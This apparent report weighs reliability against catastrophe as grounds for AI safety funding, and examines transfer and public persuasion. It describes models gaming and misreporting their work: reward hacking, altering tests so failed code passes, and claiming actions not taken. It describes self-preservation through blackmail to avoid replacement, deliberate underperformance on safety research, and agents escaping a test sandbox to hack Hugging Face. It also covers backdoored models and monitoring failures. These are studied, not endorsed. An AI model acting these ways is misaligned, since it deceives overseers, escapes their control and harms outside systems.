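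The agenda covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes. Shah and colleagues reason that a mistake involves no adversary, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing and gradual release can make it rare. Those practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. The agenda deals only with harm great enough to damage humanity significantly, and they expect mistakes to cause much less of it than misuse or misalignment.

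The agenda covers only part of Google DeepMind's safety budget, so it doesn't show that the company considers everyday errors unimportant. But the comparison with human mistakes may be too reassuring, because copies of one model can all fail at once.

Shah and colleagues differ most from Narayanan and Kapoor on whether society can learn from early failures. Shah's group argues that people "cannot wait to observe" severe harms before deciding how to prevent them, so research has to begin before there is clear evidence of the danger. They plan to train models under better supervision, then limit each model's access and monitor it constantly in case the training failed. But they assume that AI improves without sudden leaps, so developers can test their methods on weaker systems first.

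The discovery that models can recognise tests weakens the argument that minor tasks will expose a dangerous system, because a deceptive system would behave well on those tasks until it controlled something important, such as a factory. But it also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because testers noticed the problem while the stakes were still fairly low. Whether their argument holds depends on detection continuing to improve as fast as the models do, and nobody has shown that it will.

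In practice the two research programmes overlap. Shah and colleagues include faster repair of flaws in critical infrastructure among their measures against misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor support research on interpretability and on training methods that are less likely to give models the wrong goals. The dispute is mostly about which programme should get additional funding.

Resilience is also hard to achieve. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that US governments have done little to build it, even where people on both sides agree. A developer can install a monitor on its own models without outside help, but protecting schools, hospitals and power grids takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. They doubt that the federal government is good at any of these.

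## Whether work on ordinary failures also reduces the risk of catastrophe

Transfer is the degree to which fixing ordinary failures also lowers the risk of catastrophe. Project A, which reduced everyday errors, ranked far below Project B because its transfer was assumed to be low. If that assumption is wrong, concern about catastrophe and concern about reliability justify much of the same work, and a funder loses little by considering only one of them.

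Transfer can be measured as the percentage cut in catastrophe risk divided by the percentage cut in ordinary failures. Suppose a reliability project prevents 10% of ordinary failures, and a specialised project at the same cost prevents none but removes 1% of the catastrophe risk. With a transfer of 0.5, the reliability project removes 5% of the catastrophe risk, so it is better by both standards. With a transfer of 0.01, it removes only 0.1%, and a funder worried about catastrophe should choose the specialised project. At a transfer of 0.1, the two projects reduce catastrophe risk equally. Transfer can also be negative, for example if more dependable AI raises the risk of catastrophe by leading people to trust it with more than they should.

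Nobody has measured this ratio for a real catastrophe. The available evidence comes from experiments that test whether training an AI system against one kind of misconduct also reduces other kinds, and from incidents in which AI systems did limited harm.

### Why the same work might prevent both

AI companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A person or a program judges whether the model succeeded, and the model may learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI in national security, describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using ratings from people watching through a camera. The arm learned to put itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Coding models have also learned to pass automated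 checks by exploiting loopholes.

For a software company, code that passes its tests but doesn't work is an ordinary defect. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a training method that made ChatGPT possible, thinks the tendency that produces such code could also lead to an AI takeover. According to the introduction to his Hinton Lectures of November 2026, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. In the lectures, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

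Some experimental evidence links small faults to large ones. CNAS reports that models that learned to reward hack in one setting became more inclined towards sabotage and deception in others. Closing loopholes in coding tasks might therefore prevent much worse behaviour. But researchers also found that telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable kept it from leading to this worse behaviour. The model still exploited loopholes but no longer learned to break rules in general, so developers can sometimes reduce the more dangerous problem without fixing the ordinary one.

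An ordinary misunderstanding can also disable a safeguard against something worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it thought the instruction included monitoring notifications. Work on making agents follow instructions accurately would reduce such mistakes, whether the alerts guard against a minor fault or a serious attack.

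Work on ordinary failures may also reduce the risk of catastrophe because developers learn from small failures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and recover. He thinks no new model will suddenly give anyone a decisive advantage, since models are expensive to build and improve smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, similarly argues that developers can improve safeguards step by step along with the models. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

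This argument works only if failures are visible, people survive them, and later failures resemble earlier ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but doubts that careful operation alone can make the risks from much stronger systems small.

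Research on catastrophe can also help with everyday failures. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks. It now gives more weight to work that could help within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators need to know why a model misbehaved in a particular incident. A funder who cares only about reliability could therefore get some value from research that began as protection against a hidden threat.

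### How misalignment differs from unreliability

CNAS argues that a system pursuing the wrong objective needs different treatment from one that makes mistakes. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers could trace an error like that through the software's rules, but they can't do the same with a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data. Ordinary errors should still become rarer as the network improves, but misalignment may not. If a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong targets, it will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable.

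Testing can also miss misalignment. CNAS describes an agent trained on obstacle courses where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent reached the coin every time, so it seemed to have learned the task. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. More practice on the original courses would have improved its score without correcting its goal.

The errors of a misaligned system are also more likely to add up. Suppose a logistics program makes 100 errors of one unit each. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel out, and the net error is typically about 10 units. If they all go in the same direction because the program is pursuing the wrong objective, the total is 100. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may resist correction.

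An author at MIRI draws on reliability engineers' distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver soon notices a flat tyre, but may not find out that the spare is flat until they need it. Tests that tempt a model to deceive its developers can make a hidden failure evident. But if the developers then train the model until it passes, they can't tell from the test score whether it has stopped deceiving them or learned to conceal the deception.

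CNAS raises the same concern about a model's written reasoning, which sometimes contains evidence of bad intentions. Penalising such reasoning may remove the evidence without removing the intentions. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to behave harmfully only in response to certain triggers. The models passed standard safety tests and kept the harmful behaviour through further safety training. Because the researchers put the behaviour there themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often such behaviour arises on its own, but it does show that safety training can leave it in place while the visible results look good.

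The lack of a second try matters because safeguards that work today may all stop working at the same point. *Returning to ARC* makes this argument about methods for preventing malicious behaviour, and says that even optimists expect monitoring and control to break down once people can't recognise such behaviour when someone points it out. If five safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 cases. If they all depend on the same human ability, the figure could be as high as one in ten. A long record of catching everyday misconduct would not show which figure was right.

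### What training experiments have found

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on transfer within AI training. It starts with a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In some fictional tests, a model acting as a company's agent learned that the company planned to replace it and that it could blackmail an employee to prevent this. Others gave it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases.

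The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 near-copies of the tests, in which it always declined the harmful option. This lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The researchers then tried conversations that looked quite different from the tests. In these, the user, instead of the model, faced a difficult moral choice and asked for advice. The model had no tools and no reason to protect itself.

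| Training material | Amount, in tokens (word fragments) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None of the added material | none | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, harmful option declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with better reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about moral choices | 3 million | about 1% |

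Training on the advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much material. It also gave the best overall result on a broader audit of misconduct, while training on near-copies did not reduce misconduct on audits it had not targeted. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have considered the two methods equally good.

The quality of the advice was crucial. In the final step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, close to the starting rate, so conversations about ethics were not enough by themselves.

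In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harmful behaviour.

These results suggest that transfer depends on whether a fix addresses the cause of a fault, and they show that transfer can fail badly. Kutasov and colleagues trace most of the original problem to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. That training had been adequate for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act through email and other tools. They reduced misconduct somewhat faster by adding tool descriptions to the harmful requests used in training, even though the model never needed the tools.

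The experiments measured whether alignment training carries over between fictional situations. They don't show that fewer deleted databases would mean a lower risk of extinction. Kutasov and colleagues did most of their work on small and medium-sized models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack when its training encourages this. They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so what a model learns in one role may not fully apply in another.

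Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that identical training examples can teach different values. They gave two copies of a model documents that explained the same cheese preferences, using pro-American values for one copy and affordability for the other. They then trained both copies on the preferences in the same way. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, one copy went on to favour pro-American policies and the other preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Tests limited to cheese would not have revealed this difference.

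Li and colleagues used the same approach to reduce harmful behaviour by agents facing shutdown. The average rate fell from 54% to 7% in one open model and from 68% to 5% in another. An existing OpenAI method lowered the rates to 14% and 48%. The Decoder notes that Li's group studied only one form of misalignment and didn't test whether the effect would persist after reinforcement learning.

In December 2026, seven months after the paper by Kutasov and colleagues, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov's group had to try many kinds of data to find some that worked well. But a funder shouldn't assume that a fix for an ordinary failure will also do much to reduce other failures. A grant for reliability research is more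 likely to reduce other risks if the researchers also test the fix on faults it wasn't designed for.

### Whether test scores show transfer

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that more capable models often score better on safety measures. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined how common this was. For dozens of language models, they combined each model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely it correlated with results on safety benchmarks. The correlation was close for tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, but not for resistance to jailbreaks. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models tended to look less safe.

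Ren's group called presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing." Their result means that scores on some truthfulness tests would probably have risen without a safety grant, so they are poor evidence of what the grant achieved, though truthfulness still matters. In 2025 Ren and colleagues followed the study with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. They asked models what they believed, then pressured them to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Work that only makes answers more accurate may therefore do little to prevent deception.

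Models that recognise tests have since made scores harder to interpret. According to CNAS, more than 80% of the time on some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for Sonnet 4. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured rate of misalignment fell to 0%. When Anthropic researchers partly suppressed the model's internal signal that it was in a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic had trained on near-copies of its blackmail tests, which may have helped it recognise them.

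Test awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing them. But these results cover only warnings during ordinary work and don't show how a model would act if it had a rare chance to escape human control. OpenAI cautions that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

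### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. The models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that they were trying to cheat, because they thought the company might hold the answers to the test. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

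Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejects the claim that the system went rogue. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), he says it did what OpenAI had asked and cheated to do it. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) also describes ordinary beginnings. OpenAI had trained a model to persist with problems that seem impossible, and had sometimes mistakenly given it tasks that really were impossible, such as ones that needed internet access it didn't have.

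Christiano thinks the intrusion was close to how a real takeover attempt would unfold. According to the introduction to his lectures, the main things missing were the ambition to take over completely and a view of humans as obstacles to overcome. Astral Codex Ten lists several mitigating factors, including a possible fault in the test environment, but still considers the incident a clear case of misalignment. People who worry about misalignment have long predicted that an AI would cause a disaster while pursuing its assigned task.

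Both of these readings could be right. The agents may only have been trying to cheat on a test and still have behaved in a way that would be catastrophic if they had more power. It is still unknown whether more capable agents would develop the two missing features. The incident is strong evidence that pursuing a score can cause both small and large harms, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would try to take over.

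The choice of reading affects which work looks most urgent. Better isolation would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. It would not have changed their tendency to cheat, so a more capable model might find another way out. OpenAI's technical report contains separate lessons for security and alignment. According to the report, OpenAI's product safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, which suggests that ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the harm. OpenAI also warns that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. Persistence helps an agent with difficult tasks but makes it more dangerous when a task is badly designed, so an improvement in reliability may have increased the more serious risk here.

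The incident also complicates the argument that developers learn from small failures. OpenAI's agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May, and in early July they caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems, but the intrusion still happened. Patel writes that people at the company still largely didn't know how far the activity had gone. Developers can learn from an early failure only if they notice and understand it in time. Cotra calls the attack a major warning that might be the last one people get.

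Anthropic faced a similar dispute over four cases it has described in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. A critic whose complaints are listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says the company told Congress that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. If misconfiguration fully explains the incidents, the fix is better engineering, most of which existing practice probably covers. But if the models' goals also contributed, they could still behave this way in other situations after the setup is corrected.

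### Poor work on safety research

The distinction between unreliability and misalignment is even harder to draw when a model does a task badly. OpenAI reported such a case in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. On matched tasks presented as safety research, it completed only about 10% and didn't mention that it was doing worse work. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts and said that openly refusing many such tasks, like teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

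A manager who saw only the model's 10% score on safety research would probably conclude that it wasn't good enough for the job. Its 16% score on matched tasks shows a different fault, which ordinary improvement wouldn't necessarily remove. If a stronger model doubled both scores, to 20% and 32%, it would do more safety research, but the gap would grow from 6 percentage points to 12.

Models have misreported their own work in other ways. CNAS reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes claimed to have performed actions that it hadn't, while its written reasoning contradicted the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes altered the tests for its code so that failed work appeared to pass, even when its instructions forbade this. These cases give developers reason not to rely on a model's own account of how well it did, though neither shows that the model was trying to gain power.

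Hidden poor work on safety research would affect the risk of catastrophe more than the size of the gap suggests, because many plans for controlling future AI depend on AI doing the research. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and improving how developers grade models will help for the next few generations. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution. If those systems did poor work on that problem without anyone noticing, reliable performance on every other task would be little help.

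### When safety makes the eventual failure worse

Even a real reduction in failures could increase the eventual damage. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, illustrate this with a climber who is sure to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so giving it to her would make the fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
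2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to the very implausible conclusion that people shouldn't provide safety measures. They exclude ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilisation doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

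For example, suppose an AI that has not yet failed has a 50% chance of failing each year. A failure in the first year would cause 1 unit of damage, and that amount grows by half with each year the failure is delayed. The expected damage of the first failure is then 2 units. If safety work lowers the yearly chance to 40%, the first failure tends to come later, and its expected damage rises to 4 units.

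This result depends on failure being inevitable. If the danger lasts only five years, perhaps because people find a lasting solution, the expected damage is 1.53 units with a 50% yearly chance of failure, 1.64 with 40%, and 1.00 with 10%. A modest improvement in safety then slightly increases the expected damage, while a large one reduces it. The argument is also weaker if damage has a ceiling. Once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, delaying the failure further can't raise the number of deaths much, and it gives people more years of life.

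Cappelen and colleagues call the hope that safety will improve faster than danger "optimism". They argue against it that safety depends on people and institutions that make mistakes, and that it gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, whereas causing damage doesn't require such precision. They add that even if AI helps with both safety and harm, it could be disastrous if harm gets ahead even temporarily. These are reasons to doubt that safety will keep up, but they don't show that failure is certain.

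Another objection to the argument against safety measures is that it counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss an example in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it saves lives. They accept this where nothing can change the later attacks, but reply that later AI disasters are less certain and that an early one might lead people to take precautions. The argument therefore seems to depend, like the argument for transfer, on people learning from small failures. Yet in answering those who hope to learn from failures, Cappelen and colleagues argue that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. Slow learning would also reduce the benefit of letting the first failure happen early.

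People could also try to limit the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures such as antiviral drugs, unless they encourage faster development. They doubt that such measures could contain a very powerful AI, and warn that delaying failures could make them larger. But they concede that some measures may both prevent failures and limit the damage.

The argument concerns how powerful AI is, but a similar problem arises from how much people let it do. CNAS expects that as AI becomes more capable, organisations will come under pressure to give it wider access to data, command systems and the internet. If they were confident in its behaviour, they would lose their main reason to refuse. Suppose an agent has access to $1 million of assets and a 1% chance each year of a failure that would lose all of them. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. If the chance falls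 to 0.1% and the owner responds by giving the agent access to $100 million of assets, the expected loss rises to $100,000. The wider access may still be worth it to the owner, but people outside the company could bear part of the loss. Keeping the old limit on access would reduce the expected loss to $1,000, but the owner would give up some of the new uses that made the agent's reliability valuable.

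## Which argument persuades voters, governments and donors

The argument that best justifies AI safety spending may not be the one that persuades people to pay for it. Some critics complain that the catastrophe argument is too persuasive. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers this editorial.

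### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The editorial relies on the claim that hearing more about extinction makes people worry less about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or spend less on preventing them. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on worry. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

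One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk changed the ratings as follows:

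| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so a few striking results could have arisen by chance. After they corrected for this, only the changes in the first row and the rise of 0.18 were statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, which the distraction claim predicts, narrowly missed the usual threshold, but it didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. The published figures for that experiment are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect is still possible. Participants thought AI more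 likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as evidence that worries about AI add up instead of competing. The rise of 0.18 supports this, although the third experiment didn't clearly confirm it.

None of this shows what happens to budgets. Participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. A minister who gives another £10 million to alignment research may have to take it from another programme. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show how institutions set their agendas, distribute funding or choose their experts. On the choice of experts, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists believe industry insiders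 who warn of extinction, and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics.

Spending a larger share of the safety budget on catastrophic risk could still leave more money for everyday harms. If warnings of catastrophe raise a government's safety budget from £100 million to £150 million, and the share for everyday harms falls from 50% to 40%, spending on everyday harms rises from £50 million to £60 million. If the total stays at £100 million, the same change in share cuts that spending to £40 million. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't show which would happen.

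Some critics add that AI companies warn of extinction to distract people. Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the heads of these companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that academics share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10% or more. This answers the accusation about motives well, but even sincere warnings can distract people.

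### Concern about AI and its salience

Concern is how worried people tell pollsters they are about AI. Salience is how important they think AI is compared with other issues a government could deal with.

Public concern about AI is high in the United States. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). In Georgia, nearly seven in ten likely voters, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI rather than let companies regulate themselves (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *AJC poll*, 2026).

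Few American voters treat AI as a top concern. Narayanan and Kapoor note that only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup polls name AI or computers as the most important issue. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI in a survey before the November elections. The pollster David Shor, whose figures thezvi reproduces, found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week of autumn 2026 as in the whole previous year. It then ranked 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime.

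The difference matters for budgets because politicians lose little by ignoring a worry that few people vote on. The Georgia question was also about regulation, which costs voters nothing directly. None of these polls asked people whether they would pay higher taxes or give up hospital spending to fund AI safety research.

People's answers about extinction also depend on the wording. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% of Americans in an October poll saw a "high risk" that AI would cause human extinction. Shor found that 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The same person could easily answer "no" to the October question and "yes" to Shor's.

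### Which dangers make people act

On other dangers, 73% of respondents to the October poll saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which dangers would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them in sets of four to 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 sets and picked the most and least persuasive message in each. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and were the worst or second-worst theme in most groups of participants.

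In a randomised trial in March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The post adds that the largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people.

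Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives. Participants had to rank the messages, so the results show only that messages about extinction persuade less than messages about jobs. They may still persuade some people. Both tests measured what people said they would do and took place before the warnings of autumn 2026.

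These results don't show that the reliability case is more popular. Better AI might protect children from harmful chatbots, but reliability research could also add to the public's fear about jobs, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes is a better substitute for an office worker. Among the catastrophe messages, those about weapons of mass destruction had modest success, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest participants. A funder who fears an engineered pandemic may therefore find more support by describing the pandemic than by describing superintelligence.

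### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that his posts had nearly 76 million views within hours. Mint's *‘They want to slow down’* reports that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him and that two more safety researchers, from Anthropic and Google, announced their resignations that week.

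In October Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the alarm by discussing whether AI safety should be a big-tent movement, with room for people who doubt the extinction forecasts, or a small-tent one. They agree with the people they criticise that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophic and systemic harm. Before Covid-19, an international report estimated that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost only $1 to $2 per person a year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on preparedness since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that voters reward spending on relief but not on prevention. They think cybersecurity is even worse off, because hardly anyone in the field studies failures that could take down much of the internet.

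They nevertheless think warnings of extinction by AI are sincere but mistaken and counterproductive. In their view, AI makes existing dangers worse, so the remedy for engineered pandemics is better defence against pandemics, not better-aligned models. Extinction gets more news coverage than these better-grounded dangers. The [agent intrusions of the summer] received a small fraction of the attention Coxon received, partly because hacks are in the news every day and these did no known harm to ordinary people.

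This difference in coverage doesn't show that Coxon drew attention away from the intrusions. The Hugging Face hack came to light weeks before he resigned, and it had already failed to interest most of the public.

People who support the warnings draw the opposite conclusion, that talk of extinction got attention that the hacks had not. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that the reaction in Congress was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, and included members who rarely take part in debates about AI. One was Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates money to federal agencies. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, but thezvi quotes him describing a meeting planned with one representative where about six turned up and asked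 how much time was left.

Several lawmakers had already written to OpenAI about the intrusions, however, and six House members from both parties had proposed compulsory security audits in July. When Representative Lori Trahan called for action, she mentioned both the resignations and the escaped models. Senators then held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, and an observer whom thezvi quotes said the senators all already knew plenty of details about the Hugging Face hack. It seems likely that the resignations made the subject urgent and the hacks gave legislators something specific to investigate.

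Warnings of catastrophe have drawn attention in Congress but haven't yet produced money for safety research. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists the ideas that members proposed in the first days: a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause in advanced development, a ban on superintelligence and a new select committee. None of these is a budget for safety research. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

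President Trump largely dismissed the concerns and said the United States must not fall behind China, according to WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026). There was also a backlash on social media. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes claims that the warnings were a paid influence campaign for left-wing causes or for the AI companies themselves, and argues that industry insiders and political groups helped spread these claims. In *AI #189*, thezvi calls the attacks an attempt to create "negative polarization", in which people reject a view because they dislike those who hold it.

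Polarisation would hurt the catastrophe case. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, while majorities in both parties saw a high risk of hacking. A programme that needs votes from both parties may be safer if its supporters talk about hacking. Still, talk of extinction drew the crowd to Soares's meeting.

### How governments defend their budgets

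British ministers fund research on loss of control of AI without making extinction their main argument. The Alignment Project will spend its £27 million on some 60 research projects, and also offers computing power and advice from government scientists. It aims to keep increasingly powerful AI from acting in ways that people can't anticipate or control. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended it by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption", Computer Weekly reports. The backers include the Canadian and Australian governments' research bodies, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and they may have different reasons for taking part.

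Tech Policy Press' *From doomsday to due diligence* recommends this kind of argument. In response to the objection that talk of extinction helps attract attention and funding, it argues that visible short-term benefits can legitimise and sustain long-term investment. But if businesses adopt AI quickly without waiting for alignment research, or if the research produces nothing that makes customers trust AI more, a finance ministry could cut the programme for failing at its stated purpose, even if it was lowering the risk of catastrophe.

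In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute put more emphasis on crime and national security, including fraud, child sexual abuse, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons. The British government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. CAISI became the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and standards, and took on assessing foreign AI systems.

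Both bodies dropped the word "safety" but kept testing advanced models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The British one also kept its research on loss of control, but dropped bias, an everyday harm. The work closest to the catastrophe case therefore survived. Security is a separate argument that lets a government pay to prevent mass death without taking a position on superintelligence, and it appeals to voters who care about defence.

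### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way for people worried about present harms and people worried about advanced AI to work together. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who face an urgent practical problem but can't agree on principles agree on what to do and leave the reasons open. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way.

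Stix and Maas argued that a field loses influence when its researchers quarrel in public, as nanotechnology researchers did in the early 2000s. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed on specific goals and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested cooperation on norms for publishing research that people could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and limits on technology that governments or companies could use to control what people see and think.

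Outside testing can appeal both to a bank that fears outages and to a researcher who fears an AI takeover. The House bill of July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. In September, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, with OpenAI's support. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it the day after Coxon resigned, but legislators had already passed it, so Coxon's warning can't explain their votes.

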